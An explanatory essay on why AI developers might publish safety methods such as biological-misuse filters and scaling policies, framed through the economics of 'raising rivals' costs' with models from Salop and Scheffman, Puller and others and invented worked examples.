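# Publishing AI safety methods to set industry standards and raise rivals' costs

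## Why a laboratory would give away its safety work

Companies that build advanced AI models publish a good deal of their safety work, including training techniques, tests for dangerous abilities, filters on a model's answers, and policies for deciding whether to release a model. This can benefit both the public and the company that publishes. Once regulators, customers or standards bodies expect every developer to use the same safeguard, competitors that had gone without it must start paying for it. Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs", in which a company profits by making its competitors' costs rise more than its own, without having to drive them out of the market.

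Frontier developers, often called laboratories, are the companies that train the most capable and expensive models. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked mainly at firms whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train, and studied three of them: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A safety method is anything a laboratory does to make its models safer, from a training technique to a rule on when to stop. A standard is a practice that others must meet because of a law, a contract, a certificate or a court's idea of reasonable care. The leader is the laboratory that already uses a safety method and is considering publishing it, and a rival is a competing developer that does not yet use it. These roles depend on the method, so a company can be the leader on biological safeguards and a rival on another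 method.

### What care costs

A safety method costs money for staff and computing time, but lost sales may matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two examples in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The first was the strict filters, called classifiers, that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A filter strict enough to catch almost everything dangerous will also block many harmless questions, and Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by "touting their more permissive bio capabilities". The second was Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had it in February 2026 but offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work, until stronger safeguards were ready in June. He thinks the wait used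 up much of a lead of several months. Amodei was defending his company's record and put no money figure on either loss, but a biologist who keeps hitting a filter could plausibly try another product.

A careful laboratory can lose customers like that biologist to a rival that skips the filter and saves the cost of building it. If someone later misuses the rival's model, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from either company, so the rival's prices need not reflect it. Voluntary promises do not solve this problem. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant quotes a warning that when companies promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability, "incomplete enforcement could end up disadvantaging responsible actors" while irresponsible ones rush ahead.

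Publishing a safety method looks like a further sacrifice, because a laboratory that keeps a good technique to itself has something its competitors lack. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it may put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it also made models' responses more helpful.

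Laboratories still publish safety work. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with improving human feedback, the area where a competitor's gain is easiest to see. As Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, the count excludes unpublished work, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of their safety work the companies publish.

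### How giving it away could pay

Suppose the leader builds a biological filter of the kind Amodei describes and publishes an account of it, with test results and perhaps the code. When a regulator drafting a rule or a large customer drafting a contract later needs to know what a careful developer does about biological misuse, the leader's account is already available, so the leader's practice becomes the benchmark. Rivals then have to build and test a filter too, and accept that it will block some harmless questions. The biologist who had moved to the permissive product now gets the same refusals there.

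The leader's costs have barely changed, since it was already paying for the filter before anyone asked it to. It gains because its rival can no longer save money by going without one.

Any of these steps can fail. The regulator may ignore the publication, or may write a looser rule that rivals already meet. A more complete publication also lets rivals use more of the method without paying for it, which economists call a spillover. A rival that can copy the filter may meet the new standard for a fraction of what the leader spent inventing it. A laboratory that cared only about raising rivals' costs would do better to publish the requirement and keep the method secret.

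### The aim in Anthropic's words

Anthropic has been open about wanting its practices to spread. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", and in the October reply he wrote that by showing that responsible development is possible, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He added that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. On this view commercial success is part of the safety plan, which makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish the company's commercial aims from its safety aims.

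Market pressure is part of the plan too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on one way to influence other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the firms they turned down, and after a few such conversations those firms "become much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but thinks the signal is flawed, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name the practice whether or not it determined their choice. His larger objection is that a company that races to the frontier to lead by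 example also draws others into the race.

The clearest case is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic released in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, confirms that it was the first frontier safety policy, a published document in which a developer names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards that each one triggers. Anthropic lists the policy's purposes as guiding its internal procedures and informing the public, and hopes it will also be "a prototype for other companies looking to adopt similar frameworks". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended that hope to law, with companies refining such policies and governments turning the best elements into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

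By Anthropic's account, this is roughly what happened. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 revision, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and that some companies have since added biological filters resembling Anthropic's. Governments then began to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

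The order of events fits the strategy, but the causal claim is Anthropic's own. Other companies and legislators were looking at the same technology and might have arrived at something similar on their own. Adopting a framework also doesn't show what the adopter hoped to gain, so attributing Anthropic's aim to OpenAI or Google DeepMind on this evidence would be guesswork.

The 2026 revision also shows what can happen to the plan when rivals do not follow far enough. The original policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, recounts how the new version replaced this commitment, which could have stopped a release, with published goals that Anthropic grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by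 one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic gave investors a more cautious account in its share prospectus (S-1), which it filed on October 26, 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. In a passage reproduced by Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company says it has advocated, and will probably go on advocating, industry standards that could add to its compliance burdens or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors".

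Read literally, this passage describes the opposite of raising rivals' costs, because the company warns that the standards it supports might hurt it more than others. But the passage is weak evidence either way. It comes from the risk factors, which fill nearly a third of the 335-page filing by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company uses that section to list the ways shareholders could lose money, so it would not mention a hoped-for advantage over rivals there. Another passage that Lansing reproduces is more informative, because it describes something that has already happened and suggests that publishing to bind the industry may bind the publisher first. Anthropic writes that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for scrutinizing it more closely or demanding more of it than of "less transparent competitors".

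A month later Anthropic tried again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei's November essay went somewhat further. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build a more capable one. It also asked Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

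Anthropic announced a modest voluntary delay and asked for a much longer compulsory one. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original training date or can audit the delay, which is a fair objection to treating the delay as evidence of sacrifice. The longer delay would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, and who would lose more depends on how each company uses its own models in research.

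### Why the act does not reveal the motive

A laboratory may also publish to earn a reputation for care, to attract staff, or because its people fear a catastrophe that a competitor's model could cause as easily as their own. An observer has trouble telling these motives from a wish to burden rivals, because all of them are reasons to publish. For example, someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who wants to take away a rival's selling point would both want every developer to run a biological filter, so both would publish the filter and welcome a law requiring it.

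A company's sacrifice is weaker evidence of good motives than it may seem. Holding Mythos back cost Anthropic sales, if Amodei is right, but a firm can accept a loss this year to gain a favourable rule next year, and Mowshowitz reports Amodei conceding that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. Sincerity also proves little, because a rule that its sponsor honestly believes in can still shut out a smaller firm. Newcomer's *David Sacks warning about Anthropic* contrasts the company's long record of sincerity with the suspicion that regulation ends up helping incumbents, and both can be true. Whatever the motive, people can at least partly check what harm a safeguard prevents and what each developer pays to have it.

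Two kinds of reader need to know why a laboratory would give away its safety work. Someone inside a laboratory who is deciding whether to publish has to forecast whether the practice will become a standard, how much of the method rivals will get for free, and how much it will then cost those rivals to meet the standard. An official, a judge or a journalist usually arrives later, when the method is public and a requirement exists or is on its way, and has to decide whether the release served the public, excluded competitors, or did both.

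### Levelling and exclusion

Suppose a town has two taxi firms (the figures are invented). The large one has 500 cars and spends $100,000 a year, or $200 a car, on its own workshop, which checks the brakes on every car. The small one has 5 cars, never checks the brakes, and charges lower fares.

Suppose the town now requires a yearly brake check at any qualified garage, and garages charge $200. The small firm pays $1,000 a year for its 5 cars, the same per car as the large firm, and no longer saves money by neglecting its brakes. This is levelling, in which a standard removes a rival's saving from skipping a safeguard without making the rival pay more than the leader.

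Suppose instead that the town requires every taxi firm to run its own workshop. The large firm still pays $200 a car, but the small one would have to pay $20,000 a car, so it closes. This is called exclusion, where a standard makes rivals pay more than the leader for the same safeguard or keeps them out of the market.

The two rules can be distinguished by comparing what the two firms pay for the same safeguard once the rule is in force. A rise in the rival's costs, even one larger than the leader's, isn't enough to distinguish them, because both rules raise the small firm's costs and leave the large firm's unchanged. The need for brake checks doesn't settle the matter either, since the workshop rule would meet that need while also ending competition in the town. If the large firm had lobbied for that rule, it should be asked whether the garage rule would have prevented as many accidents.

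The same question applies to a laboratory's filter. A requirement to block help with biological weapons resembles the garage rule if a small developer can meet it with a published classifier at about the leader's cost. It would resemble the workshop rule if it demanded a large in-house testing team from every developer or accepted only a tool that the leader owns, even if the danger is real.

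## When raising rivals' costs pays

A stricter standard earns the leader money only if it changes what customers pay or which company they buy from. A rival whose costs go up will sell less or charge more, and the leader can then raise its own price or take some of the rival's customers. If the standard also raises the leader's costs, the gain has to cover that increase, so it is often not enough for the standard to raise rivals' costs by more than the leader's.

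### From coal wages to a general theory

Scheffman and Higgins acknowledge in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that critics have found the idea in work that predates the term, including a 1956 article on trade regulation by Aaron Director and Edward Levi. The best-known early treatment is Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of the Pennington case, in which a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to push up wages across the whole industry. This could benefit the producer because large mines relied on machinery and small ones on labour, so a wage rise added more to the cost of a small mine's coal.

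Other economists applied the idea to regulation. Maloney and McCormick, writing on environmental rules in 1982, were among those who studied firms that use politics to impose costly regulations on their rivals, and possibly on themselves. The same year, Sharon Oster gave the example of American brand-name drug makers, which lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would disadvantage generic producers.

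*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) brought such cases into one short model and gave the strategy its name. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986; published in a journal in 1987) analyzed the strategy more fully.

### Why it is more credible than selling below cost

Antitrust lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until a smaller one gives up, then raises its prices to recover the loss. This is risky because the large firm sells more units and so loses money faster than its victim, and it recovers the loss only if the victim leaves and no other firm takes its place.

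Salop and Scheffman argued that a leading firm can benefit from raising a rival's costs even if the rival never leaves the market. A rival with higher costs quickly cuts its output, so the leader can immediately raise its price or gain market share. The leader doesn't need large financial reserves, because the strategy may cost it very little. Their example is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

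The strategy is also harder to reverse, which makes the threat more believable. A firm can end a price war when its losses grow too large, but it can't repeal a law by itself. The firm also doesn't need to be dominant. Salop and Scheffman point out in their later paper that even a firm too small to influence the market price gains if its competitors' higher costs push that price up.

### How far the price must rise

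The basic model has one large firm, the leader, and many small rivals. Each rival is too small to affect the price, so it produces until its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, equals the price. The leader sells whatever the rivals leave:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the leader's output, D(p) is the total quantity buyers want at price p, and S(p, a) is the quantity rivals supply. The letter a stands for the cost-raising act, such as the strictness of a standard.

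Suppose the standard gets stricter and the leader keeps its output unchanged. Rivals now supply less, so the price climbs until buyers have cut their purchases by the same amount. Three numbers determine how far it climbs:

- e, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%.
- r, the elasticity of rivals' supply, is the percentage by which rivals expand when the price rises by 1%.
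- s is the leader's share of the market.

Write Q for total sales, Δp for the rise in price and ΔMC for the rise in rivals' marginal cost. Buyers reduce their purchases by e × Q × Δp/p. Rivals receive Δp more for each unit but pay ΔMC more to supply it, so they reduce their output by r × (1 − s) × Q × (ΔMC − Δp)/p. With the leader's output fixed, these two reductions must be equal, which gives:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r))

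The strategy pays if this price rise is larger than ΔAC, the increase in the leader's own average cost:

ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r)) > ΔAC

In an invented example, firms sell 100 million units a year at $10 each. The leader has half the market (s = 0.5), e is 1 and r is 2. A new standard adds 20 cents to rivals' marginal cost, and the formula gives a price rise of 10 cents, or half the cost increase. Supply and demand balance at the new price. The price is 1% higher, so buyers purchase 1% fewer units, or 1 million. Rivals are 10 cents worse off on each unit, which is 1% of the original price, so they cut their 50 million units by 2%, also 1 million. The leader still sells 50 million units and takes in an extra $5 million a year. If the standard adds 4 cents to the leader's average cost, the leader keeps $3 million of that, and it may gain more by adjusting its output.

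With the same elasticities and market share, a wage rise in the coal example can raise a small mine's costs more than a large mine's and still leave the large mine worse off. Suppose the small mine needs three hours of labour for a ton of coal and the large one needs one hour. A wage rise of $1 an hour adds $3 a ton to the small mine's costs and raises the price by $1.50, so the large mine gains 50 cents a ton after paying the higher wage. If the small mine needed only an hour and a half, the price would rise by 75 cents and the large mine would lose 25 cents a ton at its current output.

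The price rises most when buyers have few alternatives. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the leader gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs. For a given rise in marginal cost, the price also rises more if rivals cut their output sharply in response. When their supply is extremely elastic, as when small firms can easily enter and leave, the price rises by the full amount of their cost increase. Predatory pricing does not work in such a market because new firms enter as soon as prices recover, and Scheffman and Higgins count this among the clearest advantages of raising rivals' costs instead.

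A leader with a larger market share can gain less from raising its rivals' costs. If the leader in the example had 80% of the market, its rivals' cutbacks would have less effect on the price, which would rise by under 6 cents. On 80 million units, the leader would gain about $4.6 million, less than it gained with half the market.

If a laboratory already runs a safeguard, the change in its average cost (ΔAC) may be close to zero, in which case almost any price rise is profitable. This is true whether or not the standard is fair. In the previous section's taxi town, the large firm already checked its brakes, so it could profit from the garage rule as well as the workshop rule. Evidence that a standard was profitable for its sponsor therefore cannot establish that the standard was exclusionary.

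### Costs that do not grow with output

Some safety costs rise with use. A laboratory that runs a filter on every answer needs more computing power when its customers ask more questions. Other costs are mostly fixed, including an outside audit, a team that tests for dangerous abilities, and the staff who write and maintain a frontier safety policy. A rule that requires $20 million a year of such work would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. (These figures are an illustration, not an estimate.)

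The formula above doesn't distinguish between fixed costs and per-unit costs. A fixed cost leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged, so it gives a rival no reason to raise its price or cut its output. As long as every firm stays in the market, the price doesn't change, and the leader pays for its own audit without a higher price to offset the expense. Fixed costs instead affect whether a rival stays in business and whether a newcomer enters the market.

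Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, modelled that decision. They suppose that one of a group of identical firms can raise every firm's fixed costs, including its own. With fewer firms in a market, each survivor earns more because it gets a larger share of the total profit and because weaker competition increases that total. As a result, in most standard models a firm gains more when three competitors become two than when four become three.

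The following invented figures fit one of those models. Before fixed costs, each firm earns $58 million in a market of four, $90 million in a market of three and $160 million in a market of two. Fixed costs are $60 million, so the market supports three firms, each with a net profit of $30 million. One of them then gets a rule adopted that raises everyone's fixed costs to $90 million. The third firm would earn nothing by staying, so it leaves. The remaining two each make $160 million less $90 million, or $70 million. The firm behind the rule has more than doubled its profit, although its costs rose as much as its rivals' did.

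The strategy can pay even if the sponsor's fixed costs rise by more than its rivals' do. It can also let a firm drive out a more efficient competitor, one with somewhat lower production costs. It depends on the sponsor staying in the market while a rival leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will expect the sponsor to stay, because a firm that meant to leave would have no reason to raise its own costs first.

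An AI developer may not behave like the third firm. If its investors expect large profits later, it may absorb $20 million a year for a long time, and a leader that had counted on its exit would then pay for its own compliance without being able to charge a higher price. The effect on companies that never start is probably larger, but it is harder to see because those companies don't exist to file complaints.

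Fixed costs also affect how officials should interpret a company's lobbying. Hviid and Olczak note that compliance costs typically don't depend on output, so established firms have a reason to "gold-plate" regulation, making it more elaborate than its purpose requires, and little reason to ask for less red tape. They warn that a firm that seems to argue against its own narrow interest may actually expect to end up with fewer competitors. Anthropic's request for a compulsory delay that would also bind Anthropic is consistent with both this motive and a sincere one, so officials who know that a proposal would cost its sponsor money still know little about whether the sponsor would gain from it overall.

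### Profit, injury and consumers

For antitrust purposes, Salop and Scheffman ask whether the strategy profits the leader, whether it harms competitors, and whether it makes consumers worse off, and a strategy can meet some of these tests but not others.

A rule that raises rivals' costs can also raise their profits. This can happen when barriers keep newcomers out and the rule raises marginal cost, the cost of the last unit, more than average cost. Price tends to follow marginal cost, so every firm, including the rivals, may earn more on the rest of its output. Salop and Scheffman describe such outcomes as closer to collusion than to predation. They also show that the price can fall if the change in rivals' supply makes the leader's customers more sensitive to price.

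Consumers normally lose when costs and prices rise, but they may gain if whatever raises them also makes the product more valuable to them. Suppose a safety standard raises the price of a subscription from $20 to $22 a month. A customer who would pay $5 more for the safer product is $3 better off, while a customer who doesn't care about the safeguard is $2 worse off. Salop and Scheffman conclude that raising costs and prices without raising demand surely lowers total welfare, and that in other cases the effect depends on whether the gains exceed the losses.

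That conclusion should be applied to AI with care, because Salop and Scheffman measure welfare essentially as the gains of a product's buyers and sellers. The later paper has a separate term for effects in other markets, which they expect to be small when a regulation affects only one market, unless firms spend heavily on lobbying. But most of the people a filter against biological weapons might protect will never buy the model. Such a filter could be well worth having even if it raised prices, hurt competitors and left paying customers slightly worse off.

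Krattenmaker and Salop's *Exclusion and Antitrust* turned the theory into a two-step test for courts. A court would ask whether the conduct raised competitors' costs significantly and unavoidably, and then whether this gave the excluding firm power to raise its price. Their example is Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, which allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 not to supply its competitors, though it bought no electricity from those utilities itself. If the competitors could have bought electricity as cheaply elsewhere, their costs would not have risen and the claim against Alcoa would fail. It would also fail if enough other aluminium producers, importers or steelmakers had remained to hold prices down.

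Both steps apply to an AI standard. If rivals can meet it cheaply with a published method, their costs barely rise. If customers can switch to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change) from a developer the standard doesn't cover, the leader can't charge more, even if the standard is expensive for every rival it does cover.

### What the critics say

In 1987, the magazine *Regulation* printed Liebeler's reply, *Exclusion and Efficiency*, alongside Krattenmaker and Salop's article. Liebeler objected that rivals' costs and market prices rise for many harmless reasons, such as an improvement in quality. Property itself raises rivals' costs, he wrote, since an orange grower who builds a fence makes it more expensive for his neighbour to get the grower's oranges. If a court has the fence taken down, the grower's costs rise instead. Liebeler thought the useful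 question was whose costs ought to rise. He argued that courts can't use the two-step test to answer it, because nobody can say what the "competitive" price is until the law has settled who owns what.

Higher costs for rivals don't prove wrongdoing. A fence around an orchard can raise a neighbour's costs while only protecting the owner's property. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps a safety method to itself leaves its rivals with the cost of inventing their own, and few people would call that exclusion. This argument is weaker for a legal requirement, which goes beyond protecting the leader's property and controls how rivals run their own laboratories.

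The argument about prices reflects a disagreement over whose losses count. Krattenmaker and Salop ask why the law should protect a practice that brings a firm's shareholders $1,000 and costs consumers $800. Liebeler thinks antitrust law should maximize the wealth of society as a whole, so he would count the shareholders' gain as long as it comes from lower costs or another real improvement in efficiency.

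Boudreaux's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, published in the same magazine in 1990, points to a different weakness, which is that rivals can fight back. In his example, a firm offers suppliers $50 for every unit they don't sell to its competitors. A competitor can then offer the suppliers $51 for a promise not to sell to that firm, which can answer with $52, and so on. The bidding transfers the scheme's profits to the suppliers, so even a firm that wins a monopoly earns only a normal return.

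He aimed his argument at exclusive supply contracts, and it is strong against those. It is weaker against a public standard, because a rival can't avoid a law by paying a supplier more. The rival has to persuade the legislature, and a small firm facing a large fixed cost may not have much to spend on lobbying. A rival close to the leader's size can lobby back, however, so the leader shouldn't assume that the rule it proposes will pass unchanged.

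The most damaging criticism came from Scheffman himself. He began working on the theory as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency that suspected the major oil companies of buying too much crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. The FTC asked him whether economics could support the charge, and he found a theory that did. In their documents, the companies repeatedly worried about the independents and hinted at shutting them out. But sales figures showed that the independents were growing, largely because the major companies were selling their surplus to them.

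In a later review, Scheffman and Higgins defend the logic of the model but doubt that it often describes real markets. Ordinary competition also hurts rivals, who complain about it, and Scheffman and Higgins concede that the theory gives little guidance on distinguishing it from a strategy of raising rivals' costs. A study of Standard Oil had stood up to scrutiny, but only after very extensive work on the facts. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, recommended that for the foreseeable future "we leave raising rivals' costs to the academy".

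Except where firms used government to exclude competitors or raise their costs, Scheffman and Higgins found few credible examples of serious harm to competition, and none that convinced them the problem had been historically significant. Krattenmaker and Salop, on the other side of the debate, had likewise said that, apart from Alcoa, the cases of pure exclusion mainly involve the misuse of government processes. The evidence therefore gives more reason to examine a safety standard that a laboratory has persuaded a legislature to impose than one that spread because customers asked for it.

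## Deciding whether to publish or keep the method secret

Regulators hesitate to require a safety method that nobody has shown to work, so publishing a method that works makes a standard more likely. But rivals can copy a published method, which makes the standard cheaper for them to meet. Publishing therefore makes the leader more likely to gain a cost advantage over its rivals, but reduces the size of that advantage.

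The leader also risks a stricter rule for itself through what economists call the ratchet effect. A regulator that sees a good filter working may conclude that every laboratory, including the one that built it, can build an even better one.

### Puller's model

Environmental economists have studied a closely related problem. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled firms that invent cleaner technology knowing that their inventions will influence the standard they have to meet.

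The model has four stages:

1. The regulator announces a standard that will apply equally to every firm, such as a 10% cut in the pollution from each gallon of petrol. With existing technology, the standard may cost more than it is worth.
2. Each firm decides how much to invest in finding cheaper ways to comply.
3. The regulator looks at what the firms have invented and moves the standard up or down, to the level that now gives society the largest net benefit.
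4. The firms learn the final standard and compete for customers.

Firms have influence in the third stage because the regulator cannot bind itself, or its successors, to the standard it first announced. A firm can expect a stricter rule if it invents a cheap way to comply, and can hope for a looser one if it invents nothing. Buyers in the model don't care about the standard, so a firm can't charge more for a cleaner product.

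A firm invests in research until the benefit of doing slightly more equals the cost. Puller's third equation splits the two sides into five terms. With each term written as a positive amount of profit gained or lost, it is:

own cost reduction + raising rivals' costs = ratchet + spillover + research cost

The terms are easiest to follow with a laboratory that is improving its biological filter:

- **Own cost reduction** is what the laboratory saves because the better filter makes the standard cheaper for it to meet.
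- **Raising rivals' costs** is what it earns because the regulator, having seen the better filter, demands more of its rivals. Puller calculates this by multiplying three effects: how far the invention tightens the standard, how much the tighter standard adds to a rival's costs, and how much the laboratory's profit grows when a rival's costs rise. If any of these is zero, the laboratory gains nothing from this source.
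- **Ratchet** is what the laboratory loses because the tighter standard applies to it too.
- **Spillover** is what it loses when rivals copy part of the filter and cut their own costs.
- **Research cost** is what it spends on the improvement.

If the regulator fixed the standard in advance and kept to it, research could no longer change the rule. This would remove the ratchet and the gain from raising rivals' costs, but not the loss from copying.

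Puller then chose specific formulas for demand and costs and solved the model by computer. He measured the standard as the share of the harm from each unit that firms must remove, so 1 means all of it. A monopolist had no rivals to burden and faced only the ratchet, so it invented nothing. The regulator then set a standard of 0.77, compared with 0.90 when the regulator could commit in advance. With two competing firms, the inability to commit lowered the standard only from 0.98 to 0.97. Neither firm could safely hold back its research, because the other might go ahead, bring on a stricter rule and leave it with the higher costs.

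The two-firm result depends on each firm keeping most of its invention to itself. Puller varied the fraction of one firm's technology that the other could use for free:

| Share copied | Innovation by each firm | Standard | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.266 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.265 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.262 |
| 80% | None | 0.90 | 0.258 |
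| All | None | 0.90 | 0.258 |

As the share of an invention that rivals can copy rises from zero to all of it, the standard falls from 0.97 to 0.90. Innovation falls from 0.08 to zero, and firms stop inventing once rivals can use four-fifths of the result. Welfare, which is profits plus buyers' gains minus the harm from pollution, falls only from 0.265 to 0.258. Welfare would be 0.178 without regulation and 0.266 at best, so society keeps about nine-tenths of the possible improvement even with complete copying. In this example, copying removes the firms' reason to invent but does the public little harm, because the regulator can still impose a fairly strict standard using existing technology.

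Puller also modeled a case with no copying in which one firm could comply at lower cost than the other. He held the first firm's cost parameter at 0.25, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay for the product is 1, and raised the second firm's from 0.25 to 0.90. The first firm's investment did not rise steadily with its advantage. When the gap was small, the first firm had almost no reason to do extra research, because the regulator relaxed the standard to keep the second firm competitive. When the second firm's parameter was between 0.6 and 0.8, the first firm invested heavily and the regulator set a very strict standard, although this drove the second firm out of the market. Above 0.8, compliance was so expensive for the second firm that the regulator preferred not to regulate at all.

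The regulator in Puller's model favours no firm and aims only to maximise total benefit. In the middle range, it accepts a monopoly because buyers still gain and pollution falls. So if a safety standard eliminated a competitor, that alone doesn't show that the regulator was favouring the surviving firm.

Puller warns that these results depend heavily on the one kind of competition and the very simple formulas he assumes, and that it is hard to match any real industry to a particular set of formulas. He illustrates the theory with companies such as DuPont and Whirlpool but doesn't test it statistically. The specific numbers in his tables shouldn't be applied to AI, but the five terms are a useful list of what a laboratory should estimate.

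If the regulator taxes pollution instead of setting a standard, a better technology leads it to lower the tax. The lower tax helps the inventor's rivals as well as the inventor, so the two strategic terms change sign. A laboratory that hoped to burden its rivals would therefore prefer a uniform requirement to a charge that regulators reduce as safety gets cheaper.

The model is of limited use for deciding whether to publish because it assumes that everyone, including the regulator, can see what each firm has invented. Under that assumption, an inventor loses nothing by keeping its method secret from rivals, and copying can only hurt it. But an AI regulator may know very little about a filter that a laboratory keeps to itself.

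### An invented example with two laboratories

Suppose that two laboratories sell the same product, and that publishing can change the chance of a standard. All the figures in this example are invented. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the two laboratories' combined output, and each unit costs 10 to supply before any spending on safety. If each laboratory chooses its best output given what the other is selling, its profit is:

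(100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² / 9

A laboratory's own cost affects its profit twice as much as its rival's cost does. The leader already runs a filter that raises its unit cost from 10 to 12. The rival has no filter, and its unit cost is 10. The leader's profit is (100 − 2 × 12 + 10)² / 9, or about 821.8.

A standard would force the rival to install a filter. If the leader has kept its method secret, the rival has to develop its own, which adds 10 to its cost per unit. If the leader has published, the rival can build on the published method, which adds 5. It might even learn enough to match the leader's cost of 2.

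| | Rival's safety cost | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0 | 40.67 | 821.8 | 940.4 |
| Standard, secret method | 10 | 44.00 | 1,024.0 | 576.0 |
| Standard, published method | 5 | 42.33 | 920.1 | 747.1 |
| Standard, equal costs | 2 | 41.33 | 860.4 | 860.4 |

A standard is worth 202.2 to the leader if the method is secret and 98.3 if it is public. Publishing is better for the leader if it multiplies the chance of a standard by more than 202.2 / 98.3, or 2.06. If the rival can match the leader's cost, the standard is worth only 38.7, and publishing must multiply the chance by more than 5.23.

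Suppose the leader thinks a standard has a 10% chance if the leader keeps the method secret. Publishing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance above about 21%, or above 52% if the rival will end up with equal costs. If the chance is already 20%, a leader that expected equal costs and cared only about this source of profit would stay silent, because publishing would have to multiply the chance by 5.23, which would put it above 100%. If no regulator would ever require a method it hadn't seen, there would be no chance of a standard without publication, so any chance that publishing created would be a gain.

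The calculation assumes that the rival adopts nothing unless the standard requires it. If customers started asking for filters, the rival might install the published one by choice and win some of those customers, reducing the leader's sales whether or not a standard followed. The calculation also leaves out the ratchet. Suppose the published tests persuade the regulator to demand a stricter filter that adds another 2 to both laboratories' costs. The leader would then earn 880.1 under the standard instead of 920.1, and publication would have to multiply the chance of a standard by 3.47.

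An official can also use the table to assess a past release, but the result depends on what the regulator would have done without it. If the standard was coming anyway, publication raised the rival's profit from 576.0 to 747.1 and lowered the price from 44 to 42.33. If publication brought the standard about, it reduced the rival's profit from 940.4 to 747.1 and raised the price from 40.67 to 42.33. What the regulator would have done is hard to establish, but drafts of the rule from before the release might be good evidence.

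The rival should expect to lose from any release that profits the leader in this way. On average, the leader gains only if publication multiplies the chance of a standard by at least 2.06, while the rival gains only if the multiplier is below 1.89. If the standard costs both the same, these thresholds rise to 5.23 and 4.56, so the rival still loses whenever the leader gains. A rival that says the release harmed it may therefore be right even when the standard costs it no more than it costs the leader.

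### Being careful already and becoming careful

The leader gains from a standard with equal costs because it was already paying for the filter. When neither laboratory pays for safety, each has a cost of 10 and earns 900. A standard that adds 2 to both their costs reduces each laboratory's earnings to 860.4, so a laboratory that had spent nothing on safety loses from it. The careful leader was earning only 821.8 before the standard, so it is better off.

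If a standard adds a to a laboratory's own cost and b to its rival's, the expression in brackets changes by b − 2a. A laboratory that was not already paying therefore gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice its own. When its own cost rises by 2, a rise of 4 for the rival leaves its profit at exactly 900, and a rise of 5 lifts it to 920.1. (This is the Salop and Scheffman condition for two firms, since the price rises by a third of the combined increase and has to rise by more than a.)

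*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) derives the same condition and uses it to explain why a firm might adopt an expensive clean technology before any law requires it. In the model, the firms know how much the technology costs but the government doesn't, and the government would like to require it only if it is cheap. One firm can use the technology more cheaply than the other and would profit from regulation whether the technology was cheap or expensive, so the government has no reason to believe that firm when it says the technology is cheap. Using the technology early is more persuasive because it reduces the firm's profit, and reduces it more if the technology is expensive.

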